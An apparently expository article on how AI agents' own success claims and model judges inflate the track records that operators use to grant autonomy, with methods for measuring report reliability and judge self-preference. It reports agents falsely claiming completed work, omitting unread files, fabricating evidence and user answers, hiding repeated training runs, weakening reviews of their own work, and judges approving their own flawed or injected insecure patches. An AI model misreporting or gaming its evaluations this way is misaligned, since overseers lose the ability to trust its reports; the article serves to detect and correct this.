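# Keeping an AI agent's own inferences from inflating its track record

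## How an agent's own judgement gets into its track record

An AI agent is a software system, built around a language model, that plans and acts towards a goal with little human input. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as working in a loop. At each step, the model writes text that revises a plan or calls a tool, such as a web search or a payment system. The tool's result or error message goes into the next step, and the loop runs until the agent decides that it has finished or reaches a limit on steps, time or cost. The transcript is the step-by-step log of one task's messages, tool calls and tool results. An agent's track record is the stored results of its past tasks, which an operator uses to decide how much the agent may do unsupervised.

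Some operators now tie permissions to that record. AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes a design in which agents that process refunds or delete accounts move between four sets of permissions, called autonomy tiers, based on a score over their last 50 actions. *Progressive Trust (PT) for Agentic AI Governance Systems* (Sato, 2026) drafts an internet standard under which a good record leads to a recommendation for wider authority and a human approves each increase. Users also do this informally. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, let it run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users give it more freedom. All of these decisions are only as reliable as the results they are based on, which the agent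 itself or another model often supplied.

### Four kinds of outcome

Suppose a customer returns a pair of shoes to an online shop and asks the shop's agent for a $60 refund. The shop has four ways to learn how the case ended.

| Kind of outcome | Where the result comes from | The shoe refund as an entry |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reported | Only the agent's own statement | The agent writes "your refund has gone through" and closes the case as a success |
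| Model-inferred | A model's conclusion from indirect signs | The customer does not write back for three days, so the system counts the case as solved |
| Model-graded | A language model that reads the transcript or the output and assigns a result | A second model reads the conversation, finds a call to the refund tool and passes the case |
| Grounded | A check on the state of the world, which the agent can neither write to nor influence except by doing the task | The payment processor's ledger shows $60 going to the customer's card |

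Anthropic's developer guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes what an agent says from the outcome of its task. An agent may end by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, uses the term "false success" for cases where the agent says the task is done and the state of the system shows it is not. In one of his examples, an airline agent announces a $686 refund, but the database has no record of it. An agent that admits it cannot make a requested change and hands the customer to a human has also failed, but its report is correct and doesn't inflate its track record.

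A result stored in a database is not grounded if it only records the agent's own claim. In AppWorld, a set of test tasks in personal apps such as email and payments, agents finish by writing a status, success or fail, into a supervisor's database. Advani found that two of the four agent designs in the published results wrote "success" every time they finished, whatever had happened. A sample test in Anthropic's guide, which checks that a refund has the status "processed", could have the same problem. In a live shop, that status is a grounded outcome only if the agent cannot set it without moving the money. Otherwise the shop has to check the payment processor's ledger.

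Inferred outcomes are common in customer service, where vendors bill by them. Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes* gives the terms for Fin, an agent sold by the software company Intercom. If a customer leaves after Fin's last answer without asking for more help, Intercom counts an "assumed resolution", even if the customer left frustrated. It deducts the resolution if the customer later returns to the same conversation for help. Zendesk, another vendor, waits for 72 hours of inactivity and also requires a model to confirm that the bot's response was relevant, so its count is partly inferred and partly model-graded. But a response can be relevant without solving the problem, and a customer who believes that a refund is on its way has no reason to write back within 72 hours, whether or not the shop has sent it.

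Definitions of this sort can also change while a record is being kept. Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) describes one such change. Until May 2026, the company's reported rate of automated resolutions included only cases with additional signals that the outcome was complete and satisfactory. It now also includes cases that had no human involvement or follow-up. Zendesk warned customers that their rate might rise, applied the new definitions to as much as two years of past conversations, and continued to bill only for the verified cases. An agent could therefore have crossed an operator's fixed promotion threshold that month with no change in its work.

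A customer's visible satisfaction is not much better evidence of success than silence. Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026), in *GAUGE*, had three people rate 150 conversations between customer-service agents and simulated customers, then compared the ratings with a check based mainly on the state of the database. Of the conversations that the raters found satisfying, 57.5% had failed the customer's task, compared with 57.3% of all 150. Knowing that a conversation went pleasantly therefore didn't help predict whether the customer got what they came for. The sample held more failures than the ordinary mix of tasks, so these percentages are a poor guide to how often agents fail in a real shop.

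### Three measures of error

The true-positive rate and the false-positive rate can be measured for any source of results, whether it is the agent's own report, a rule about silence or a judge (a language model that grades its own work or another model's). The true-positive rate is the share of real successes that the source marks as successes. The false-positive rate is the share of real failures that it marks as successes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the older terms from medical testing, sensitivity for the true-positive rate and specificity for one minus the false-positive rate.

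Many graders give a score instead of a pass or fail. Researchers usually report the AUROC for these graders, which is the chance that a random success scores higher than a random failure; 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The satisfaction ratings that Bodhwani and colleagues collected had an AUROC of 0.44. On a larger set of conversations, a judge that could see the tool calls and the customer's goal reached 0.73. But AUROC measures only the order of the scores. A judge that ranks every success above every failure can still inflate the record if the pass mark is so low that the failures pass too.

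### A refund agent with 1,000 closed cases

For example, a shop might give an agent wider permissions once its success rate reaches 88%. Its refund agent has closed 1,000 cases, succeeding in 800 and failing in 200, so its true rate of 80% is too low to qualify. But the operator sees only the record. If the record counts all 800 successes correctly and also counts 80 of the 200 failures as successes, a false-positive rate of 40%, the agent's recorded rate is 88% and it gets the wider permissions.

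Random error alone would not bring this about. If *s* is the true success rate, then the rate that a grader's marks will show on average, as Lee and colleagues derive it, is

recorded rate = true-positive rate × *s* + false-positive rate × (1 − *s*)

A grader that misjudges 10% of successes and 10% of failures would correctly mark 720 of this agent's 800 successes and pass 20 of its 200 failures, for a total of 740. The total would be too low because the agent has four successes for the grader to misjudge for every failure. It would be too high only if the grader's false-positive rate were more than four times the share of real successes it misses. Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge that passes 30% of failures and misses 10% of successes. That judge overstates the success rate of any agent whose true rate is below 75% and understates it for any agent above that, including this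 one, which would be credited with 780 successes.

Model judges' errors tend to be much more lopsided than that. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models check feedback that models had written on 366 faulty student programs, and compared the verdicts with those of human experts. Most of the judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. They therefore passed more than 75% of failures and rejected less than 4% of successes. The first rate is more than 18 times the second, and a ratio of 4 would be enough to inflate the refund agent's record.

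This test covered only one kind of task, and the judges differed. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 53.5% of the invalid feedback but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback. At those rates, the refund agent's record would show about 763 successes, fewer than it earned. Kirgis and colleagues also list scoring faults that lowered agents' results, including a bug that led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on one set of test tasks. A model judge is therefore more likely to inflate a track record than to deflate it, but either can happen, so an operator has to measure the accuracy of the grader in use.

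Self-reports and silence are biased in the same direction, for simpler reasons. An agent that has issued a refund has the tool's confirmation in its transcript and little reason to report a failure, and a customer who has the money has little reason to complain, so few real successes are missed. But in the retail tasks that Advani studied, nearly half of the failures ended with the agent claiming success. Collecting more cases from the same source would not remove this bias, and would make the operator more confident in the wrong figure.

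A grader's overall accuracy can hide the problem completely. A grader that passed every refund case would be right 80% of the time and would report a success rate of 100%. In Jain and colleagues' data, where only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, a grader that passed everything would be right more than 90% of the time. The promotion decision depends on whether the agent has 200 failures or no more than 120, and this grader misses every failure.

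### Mistakes, trained habits and deception

A false entry may begin as an honest mistake. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 69.3% of the unfaithful claims it examined overstated the task's success. In one case the agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done". It had pushed to the main repository, but the change the user wanted updated tracked a branch in a contributor's own copy. The agent need not have meant to mislead anyone. It mistook a good intermediate result for the final one, as a refund agent might mistake "request accepted" for "money sent".

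Training can also teach a model to make unfinished work look finished. If the grader that assigns rewards reads the closing message and not the database, a convincing claim of success gets the same reward as actual success. Judges seem susceptible to this. On a scale from 0 to 1, the three that Advani examined for this effect rated transcripts with the vocabulary of completion about 0.3 points more complete than transcripts with the vocabulary of failure, whatever the real outcome. He also found that one reasoning model, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, reasoned that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

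*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) documents overclaiming by agents that were not pressured or instructed to lie. An agent overclaims when its final report describes work that the transcript shows it did not do. The paper notes that Anthropic and OpenAI now track false claims of completion in their own models. Training is a plausible cause of overclaiming, but this is still inferred from the agents' behaviour.

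Deception is the hardest of these to establish because it depends on what evidence the agent had when it made its claim. The case studies in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) come close to establishing it. Their logs contain lines such as "Dose found: None", after which the agent gives a definite answer that no valid source supports. Some agents also wrote a synthetic report, then read and analysed it as if it were evidence. Because the pattern appears across different model families, the paper attributes it to general incentives to "finish the task". If that is right, the same behaviour can be both a trained habit and a deception.

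Under any of these explanations, the record shows a success where the shop has a failure, so an operator can correct the count without knowing the agent's motive. The motive matters more when choosing a remedy. Asking the agent to look again may be enough to catch a mistake, but an agent that habitually claims completion may just repeat the claim, and a deceptive one may tamper with any check it can reach. A grounded outcome is reliable in all three cases because the agent can affect it only by doing the job.

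Grounded outcomes cost money and do not exist for every task, so most operators will start from a mixed record. They can first measure how often the agent's reports of success are true, then check whether model graders overrate their own work and correct the graders' marks against cases with known results. They can then look for outcomes that the agent did not produce, store the origin of every entry, and keep self-judged results out of the agent's memory and training data, where one error can lead to others. The whole record is audited before anyone relies on it. The rule for promotion is set last, because a sensible threshold depends on how far the entries can be wrong.

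## Finding out what an agent's report of success is worth

An operator can measure how reliable an agent's reports are by recording each report and checking separately how the task ended. For the refund agent, that means saving its closing statement and then looking for the refund in the payment processor's ledger. The operator should define success before the run and hide the check from the agent, which might otherwise work towards passing it.

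Each run then belongs to one of three groups. In a success, the check confirms that the agent did the work. In an admitted failure, the check shows that the agent did not do the work, and the agent says so in its report. In an unadmitted failure, the check shows that the agent did not do the work, but the agent reports success or leaves the problem out. Runs that end without a report, for example because the agent reached its step limit, need a separate label so that nobody counts them as admitted failures.

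A developer used this design for a small test of browser agents. Mistral Small and gpt-oss-120b each attempted four tasks 20 times, for a total of 160 runs. After the agent stopped, a program compared the web page with a success condition that the agent had never seen. The agents succeeded in 64 runs and reported success in 91 runs that had failed. The other five runs reached the step limit without a report. No agent reported that it had failed. Both models completed all their login runs, but together they failed 38 of the 40 runs of a task that involved keeping count over several steps.

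The exception came when the developer deliberately broke the login task by clearing the browser's cookies halfway through and reloading the page. Mistral Small then reported the failure in 18 of 20 runs, because the login page had visibly come back. Agents did much worse with less obvious failures. Another model, Llama 3.3 70B, sometimes logged in, clicked the "Logout" link, and then cited the returning "Login" link as evidence of a successful login. One person designed, ran and checked these tests on a few simple tasks, so the exact rates may not carry over to other agents. But an agent can evidently report one kind of failure reliably and never report another. An operator who tests the refund agent only with an obvious breakdown, such as an offline payment system, could therefore trust its reports far too much.

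### How much a claim of success should change the estimate

A claim of success is informative only if the agent sometimes makes a different claim when it fails. In the browser test, every run that ended with a report ended with a claim of success, so reading the reports did nothing to separate the 64 successes from the 91 failures. The likelihood ratio measures how much a claim helps:

likelihood ratio = share of successes reported as successes ÷ share of failures reported as successes

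This is the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate, with the agent in the role of grader. A ratio of 1 means that the claim carries no information. To apply the ratio, the operator starts with the odds of success, meaning the number of successes for every failure, and multiplies:

odds after reading the claim = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose the refund agent correctly reports all of its 800 successes but also reports 45% of its 200 failures as successes, which is close to the share of false successes that Advani found in retail tasks. The record then contains 800 + 90 = 890 successes, a rate of 89%, which passes the shop's 88% threshold and gets the agent promoted.

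The likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 0.45, or about 2.2. This raises the odds from 4 to 1 to about 8.9 to 1, so a case that the agent reports as a success has a 90% chance of being one. That chance is high mostly because the agent usually succeeds. If it succeeded only half the time and reported in the same way, its claims of success would be true in 69% of cases.

In this example, the agent's reports of failure are much more reliable than its reports of success. All 110 failures it reports are real, so the shop can accept them without checking and limit its checks to the 890 claimed successes.

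### Reviews that left files unread

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* provides the most detailed measurement of this kind. Its test suite, OverclaimBench, has five tasks in which an agent reviews a collection of 100 to 519 files and writes a one-page brief. One task is a security audit of a billing service, and another is a check of 240 mathematical proofs. Each collection contains one to four planted defects. Every collection fits within the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of each of the proprietary models, so those agents had room to read everything. The prompts asked the agents to state how they had scoped their review.

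The researchers tested 12 models, eight proprietary and four with downloadable weights, with 20 runs per task. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the tasks, which left 1,140 runs. A program counted a file as read if any tool result contained at least one line unique to that file. This standard is lenient because an agent could get credit for a file from a keyword search alone. Even so, the agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs.

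A judge, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared each incomplete run's report with the list of unread files. In 19.6% of these runs, the agent disclosed that its review was partial. In 52.8% it claimed a complete review, and in 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. The paper calls the last two groups misleading, and together they make up 80.4% of incomplete runs. When the researchers repeated the judging eight times, all eight verdicts agreed for 91.1% of runs. This shows that the judge was consistent, but agreement with human readers would be stronger evidence that its verdicts were correct.

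Some of the false claims were extreme. For example, Claude Sonnet 5 reported that it had read all 240 proofs in full when it had opened only one.

Of 1,000 runs, about 321 would be complete and 679 incomplete, and in about 546 of the incomplete runs the report would disclose no gap. If every complete run also reports no gap, the likelihood ratio of such a report is about 1.24. A user would receive 867 of these reports, of which 321, or 37%, describe a complete review, compared with the 32% chance the user could have assumed before reading the report. The researchers did not classify the reports of complete runs. If some of those reports disclosed gaps that did not exist, the ratio would be even lower.

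The table applies the same calculation to two individual models and to the other examples so far. It assumes that agents report their real successes as successes.

| Agent and task | Chance of success before reading the report | Share of failures not admitted | Likelihood ratio | Chance of success if the report admits no failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund agent (invented figures) | 80% | 45% | 2.2 | 90% |
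| OverclaimBench, Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59% | 1.7 | 52% |
| OverclaimBench, all 12 models | 32% | 80% | 1.2 | 37% |
| OverclaimBench, GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 96% | 1.04 | 23% |
| Browser test, runs with a report | 41% | 100% | 1 | 41% |

Agents that left files unread but claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, while agents that opened every file missed 32.4%. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed the most, 76.8%, but their reports gave the user a reason to look further. Even opening every file did not ensure a correct review. Some agents opened a faulty proof, restated the wrong step in its correct form, and then certified the proof.

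In a separate experiment with six of the models, the researchers either prohibited or required the use of subagents, which are further agents that do part of the work and report back. Requiring subagents cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600, but it also made the agents' reports less informative. The share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, which lowers the likelihood ratio from about 1.24 to 1.07. An operator who made this change would therefore have even less reason to consult the agent's reports, even though its work had improved.

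The rates come from demanding tasks. The researchers chose large, nested collections partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They developed the tasks mainly using Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model. The refund agent's cases are much shorter, so 80% would be a poor guess for the share of its failures that it doesn't admit.

### Misleading reports without a false sentence

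An agent can also mislead a reader with true statements. In one OverclaimBench run, GPT-5.6-terra reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a payments service. The report was true, but an agent can compile a file without reading it, and this one had never opened 85 of the modules.

Research write-ups can have the same problem. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a technique for training models. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement, while Sol's brought 15% of the gain from a recent human technique, after an adjustment for slower training. Both models inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs, which gives random variation more chances to produce a good score. Their transcripts show that they recognised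 this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well.

Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them at all. Both write-ups described the new mechanisms at length without making clear that these mechanisms did little or came from earlier work. Owen and Bye conclude that the write-ups weren't directly untrue, but that a human would still have to check all of the research carefully.

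A report could therefore pass a sentence-by-sentence fact check and still give a false impression. To catch this, an operator has to know what the agent left out, including how many attempts it made. One precaution is to decide before the work starts how many attempts will count, and afterwards to rerun the agent's chosen method without the agent's involvement.

### Reports from real programming sessions

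Several studies have examined agents' reports outside test suites. Most of the evidence comes from SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions that developers chose to record while using programming agents on their own projects.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared agents' final messages with the logged actions in 5,851 of these sessions. On average, a final message referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions. Much of this omission is unavoidable, since the typical session had 59 actions and the typical message made four claims. Messages left out only about 1.6 percentage points more in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so brevity was not a useful warning sign. The further an agent had departed from its stated plan, the more its final message tended to resemble the plan instead of what it had done. An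 operator who stores only final messages therefore loses most of the evidence needed to check them.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* measures how often reports are wrong. Its researchers read one report from each of 435 SWE-chat sessions alongside the record of the agent's work. In 37.24% of the reports, they found at least one claim that the record contradicted or did not support. They also sorted 339 claims that agents had taken back after a user challenged them:

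| Type of unfaithful claim | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | The agent reported that all changes were in place, but some of the page's controls still worked the old way |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 pending to-do items when there were ten |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | The agent presented a guess about why audio was silent as the established cause |
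| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent reported a new version as "deployed and healthy", but the health check had covered the old one |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because some claims belong to two types. They include only errors that a user noticed and the agent conceded, so errors that are hard to notice are probably underrepresented.

Not all of these errors damage a track record. An agent may miscount to-do items and still finish its task, but if it misreads a health check, it may record a failure as a success. So the 37.24% is not a rate of false success. The errors still took time to sort out, with an average of 4.3 further user messages and almost 13 minutes of recorded agent activity after a user challenged a claim.

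The same researchers built a detector, based on GPT-6 Astra, that compares each claim in a report with the transcript. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were in fact unfaithful. When they simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60%, and 79% of those it flagged were unfaithful. A detector like this would help an operator screen many reports, but it can only find conflicts between the report and the transcript. If the payment tool returns "accepted" and the bank later rejects the transfer, the refund agent's report will match its transcript even though the customer hasn't received the money.

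*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) covers 8,600 sessions, some from SWE-chat and some from the staff of Transluce, the research organisation that ran the study. The study used a model judge to identify "overselling", where a user relying on the agent's messages would think the work was more complete or better verified than the transcript supports. Overselling counted as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going live. Severe overselling occurred in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions, and in 1.9% an agent seriously weakened or avoided a review of its work.

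In one severe case, an agent asked the user 16 questions through a faulty tool that returned only empty answers. The agent made up the user's choices and saved them in a file for other agents to follow. Including milder cases, Transluce found overselling in 34.7% of SWE-chat sessions and 5.7% of its own sessions.

### Why the published rates differ

Rates of 80%, 37% and 2% for misleading reports can all be correct because they measure different things. The refund agent reported 90 failures as successes, which is 45% of its failures, 10% of its reported successes and 9% of all its cases. If the shop counted only large refunds as severe, and five of the 90 were large, the severe rate would be 0.5% of all cases.

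OverclaimBench's 80.4% is a share of incomplete runs. As a share of all runs, it would be about 55%. The SWE-chat studies' rates are shares of all reports or sessions, including many with no failure to hide. Transluce's 1.8% also leaves out the milder cases, which were far more common.

The tasks and the rules for counting differ as well. OverclaimBench uses long, tedious reviews, in which an agent can save a lot of work by skipping files, while the SWE-chat sessions come from whatever the developers were doing. Transluce's judge counted a misleading message even if the agent corrected it later, whereas OverclaimBench counts only what the agent finally delivered. Transluce used the same judge for both its groups of sessions and still found overselling six times as often in one as in the other. The models, tasks and users could all have contributed to that gap.

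Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also used a model to check each claim in a report against the log, and it marked 35.3% of claims as unsupported. This figure is close to the other two SWE-chat results, 37.24% and 34.7%, but it doesn't confirm them, because it is a share of claims instead of reports or sessions, and because the model failed its validation check. A person coded 99 of the claims by hand and found 63 unsupported. The model had accepted 37 of those 63, a false-positive rate of 59%, and had rejected only 7 of the 36 supported claims. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich published the failed check and drew no conclusions from the 35.3%. Their one-in-eleven figure is safer, because a model that matches claims to actions too readily could only have made it too high.

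The studies also don't show whether agents' reports are improving. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real sessions, found that problems overall became less frequent per user message between February 2025 and April 2026, but that inaccurate reports made up a growing share of them. Inaccurate reports could therefore have become either more or less frequent.

None of these studies of real sessions gives the share of failures that agents reported as successes, which is the most important gap for the refund shop. To calculate it, researchers would need to know which tasks failed, and those who have only a transcript usually can't restore the original system to find out. The shop can check its ledger, so it is better off measuring the rate for its own agent than relying on a published one.

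### How many cases to check

The measurement needs a good number of failures, and a random sample of a fairly reliable agent's work contains few. If the shop checks 100 cases at random, it should expect about 20 failures. If the agent reported nine of those as successes, the estimated share of failures it reports as successes is 45%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 26% to 66%. At the lower end, the full record of 1,000 cases would show a success rate of 85%, and at the upper end 93%. The shop's threshold of 88% lies between them, so the shop can't tell from this sample whether false reports are enough to get the agent promoted. To narrow the margin to about 10 percentage points either way, the shop would need roughly 95 failures, which means checking about 475 cases.

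The shop could find failures faster by testing the agent on cases it is likely to get wrong, as long as these resemble failures in ordinary work. A refund that the bank silently rejects an hour later is a better test than one that produces an error message, because an agent that admits a visible error may still report the rejected refund as paid.

Spreading the checks over several days also helps. The developer of the browser test ran Llama 3.3 70B on the login task in eight sessions with the same code and prompt, and the share of runs that ended in a failure the agent didn't report ranged from 10% to 60%. In three earlier sessions, before the developer fixed the test's settings, the share had looked stable at 60%, 60% and 50%.

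## Testing whether a model grades its own work too kindly

When a shop has too many cases to check by hand, it can use a language model as the judge. The model that runs the agent is a convenient choice, but it may grade the agent too kindly for two reasons. The first is self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs over equally good ones by others. The second is self-attribution bias, a model's tendency to rate the same action higher when the conversation presents it as the model's own.

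The refund shop could test for self-preference by giving the judge unlabelled transcripts from the shop's agent and from an agent built on another model, then checking whether the judge passes more of its own model's failures. It could test for self-attribution bias by asking the agent at the end of a conversation whether the refund succeeded, then showing the same transcript to the same model in a new conversation and comparing the answers. Moving the question to a new conversation can remove self-attribution bias, but it won't remove self-preference.

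### Unearned credit and unrecognised merit

A judge that often votes for its own answers may simply have written better ones, so anyone measuring self-preference has to know which answers were better. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, split a judge's net bias into two parts:

bias = (1 − *s*) × *u* − *s* × (1 − *m*)

Here *s* is the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer really is better. The judge votes for its own answer with probability *u* when that answer is worse and with probability *m* when it is better. The first product is the share of comparisons in which the judge votes for its own answer though it is worse, and the second is the share in which it fails to vote for its own answer though it is better.

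Suppose a judge compares its answers with a competitor's on 100 questions, and its own answer is better on 60 of them. If it votes for itself on 90% of those 60 and on half of the other 40, it gives itself 54 correct votes and 20 incorrect ones. The total is 74 votes instead of 60, a bias of 14 percentage points.

This is the earlier formula for a grader's recorded success rate minus the true rate, where *u* is the false-positive rate and *m* the true-positive rate, so it also applies to a judge that marks one transcript at a time. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out. A judge that gave itself 12 unearned votes and failed to vote for 12 of its own better answers would have a bias of zero, despite 24 wrong verdicts. Studies of self-preference therefore concentrate on *u*, how often a judge favours its own work when that work is worse.

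### How much of the effect is favouritism

The two best-known explanations of self-preference date from 2024. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) summarises Panickssery and colleagues as showing that GPT-4 could recognise its own text and linking this ability to its preference for that text. Wataoka and colleagues proposed that judges favour text that is predictable to them. A model's own writing is usually predictable to it, so a judge could favour its own work without recognising it.

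Roytburg and colleagues question how much self-preference there is to explain. A model that gets a question wrong may also be bad at judging answers to it, so its vote for its own wrong answer may be little better than a guess. They tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, keeping the competing answer the same. If the judge votes for its own wrong answer 50% of the time and for the other model's wrong answer 45% of the time, only the five-percentage-point difference counts as self-preference.

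They applied this comparison to four earlier experimental designs, with 37,448 pairs of answers. On average, it removed 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the individual results lost statistical significance. The paper's introduction and conclusion make clear that 10.4% of the self-preference remained, though its abstract could be read as saying that 89.6% did.

The figure matches a simple average over 50 combinations of judge and task, leaving out the news summaries. In 16 of them the drop was more than 100%, meaning the judge favoured other models' wrong answers over its own. Capping those drops at 100% gives an average of about 85%, so the conclusion doesn't depend on them.

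The judges also varied widely around the average. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, Llama 3.1 8B favoured its own wrong answers over other models' wrong answers by only 0.3 points. The difference was 19.3 points for Qwen2.5 72B, and it grew steadily with model size within the Qwen2.5 family. Most of the judges were from 2024 or earlier, so the average may be a poor guide to current ones.

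In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested newer judges on criteria that a program can check. One test set, IFEval, contains instructions such as "no commas". Another, LiveCodeBench, contains programming problems, and the judge predicts whether a solution passes each test. For each of 12 judges, they divided how often it wrongly passed its own failures by how often it wrongly passed the failures of models from other families. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

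On IFEval, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but most were close to 1 and only two clearly differed from it. On LiveCodeBench, eight were clearly above 1 and six were above 1.5, which means those judges were over 50% more likely to pass a failure if it was their own. GPT-5's ratio was 20, partly because 97% of its verdicts were right. It rarely passed other models' failures, and dividing by a small number gives a large ratio.

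A strong model's failures may also be harder to spot. Pombal and colleagues therefore grouped the solutions by how accurately all 12 judges had marked them and recalculated the ratios within each group. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups and fell to zero in the group that was easiest to mark.

The two papers' headline results conflict less than they seem to. Suppose a judge passes 30% of its own failures and 20% of other models' failures. Pombal and colleagues would report that the judge is 50% more likely to pass its own failures, while Roytburg and colleagues would attribute two-thirds of the 30% to poor judgement. Roytburg and colleagues found that an average of 10.4% remained after they accounted for poor judgement. This converts to a ratio of about 1.12, within the range Pombal and colleagues found on IFEval.

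GPT-5's ratio of 20 on LiveCodeBench is harder to reconcile with that average. It means that GPT-5 would have given itself about 95% fewer false passes at the rate it gave them to unrelated models. An operator can't predict a judge's self-preference from its general ability. The Qwen results suggest that stronger judges may have more self-preference, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost as accurate as GPT-5 on LiveCodeBench and had a ratio of only 1.8.

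Self-preference can also change scores by enough to matter for a promotion threshold. Pombal and colleagues measured it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with human-written criteria, some of them subjective. After they adjusted for each judge's general leniency, the small model Gemma 3 4B overrated itself by almost 11 points out of 100 and GPT-5 by 4.6. The two Llama 4 models, however, were less likely to pass their own failures than other models' failures.

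They also repeated the comparison on criteria that GPT-5 and another model had both failed, which is close to Roytburg and colleagues' method. GPT-5 was still 1.46 times as likely to wrongly pass itself as to wrongly pass Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, no program can decide whether a medical answer communicates well, so the reference verdicts came from a majority vote of five models and may be wrong.

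### Hidden names and visible labels

Hiding the author's name seems to do little to stop a model from favouring its own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model had written which. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven did. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

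When the researchers showed the models' names for 200 of the questions, the average gap fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. The judges must therefore have been responding mostly to something in the answers, such as their style or choice of evidence. A model may also judge answers by the same idea of good medical advice that it used to write its own. Physicians have not finished reviewing the answers, so we don't yet know how often a judge's higher opinion of its own answer was wrong.

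The study also shows that simply counting how often a model prefers its own answers can miss the effect. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answer above a competitor's in only 18.8% of comparisons, but its answers were the weakest of the eight, and the other judges ranked them even lower than it did.

If models prefer their own work because of its style, removing the style should remove the preference. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested this by having ten models choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, so no model wrote any text. A simple classifier could still identify which model had made the choices 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Self-preference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the choices and the strictness of the judges, and left out two judges that gave almost everything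 the same scores.

The models' own choices should have been the most predictable to them, so this result is evidence against predictability as the main cause. Pombal and colleagues' data support the same conclusion. On LiveCodeBench, the judges' self-preference ratio was 1.88 for outputs they identified as their own and 0.72 for those they did not. But whatever makes an output recognisable could also make it appealing, so recognition may not be the cause.

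Chae and colleagues then told the judges that a set of choices was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Scores were 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale under the first label, whichever model had made the selection. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label, and most both raised their scores under that label and lowered them under the other. In a second test, on research proposals, the same labels raised overall scores by about 0.2 points out of 10 but lowered feasibility scores.

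A model's name may affect a judge less than the words "your own" because the name identifies the judge's answer only if the judge knows its own name. Removing phrases like "your earlier work" from the judge's instructions is easy and probably worthwhile for the refund shop, but the medical results suggest that much of the self-preference would remain.

### Rating an action in the conversation that produced it

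The position of text in a conversation can imply who wrote it, even without a label. Khullar and colleagues tested this by having models rate the same action in different positions. In the baseline, the action appeared in a user's message in a new conversation. In a second format, it appeared as the model's own earlier message, followed by a request to rate it. In a third, the model produced the action and rated it in a single response. They tested ten models on tasks that included writing code, handling email and operating a computer.

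In one test, GPT-5 wrote patches (proposed code changes) for real software problems and then rated their correctness. The projects' own tests determined which patches worked. When GPT-5 rated the patches in a new conversation, it scored the faulty patch above the working one in about 1% of pairs containing one of each (AUROC 0.99). The rate was about 8% when the patch appeared as GPT-5's earlier message (AUROC 0.92) and about 11% when GPT-5 wrote and rated the patch in one response (AUROC 0.89).

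Most of the change came from higher ratings for faulty patches, which brought them closer to the ratings of working patches. A stricter pass mark would exclude some faulty patches but also reject more working ones, so it can't fully correct for the bias.

The effect could be larger when models judged safety. The researchers planted comments in code that told the model to do something insecure, and kept the patches where it complied. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve such a patch when it appeared as their own work. In a simulated email task, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing confidential documents as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but as 0 when it had just disclosed them itself. Changes in the other direction also occurred, but were five to ten times less common.

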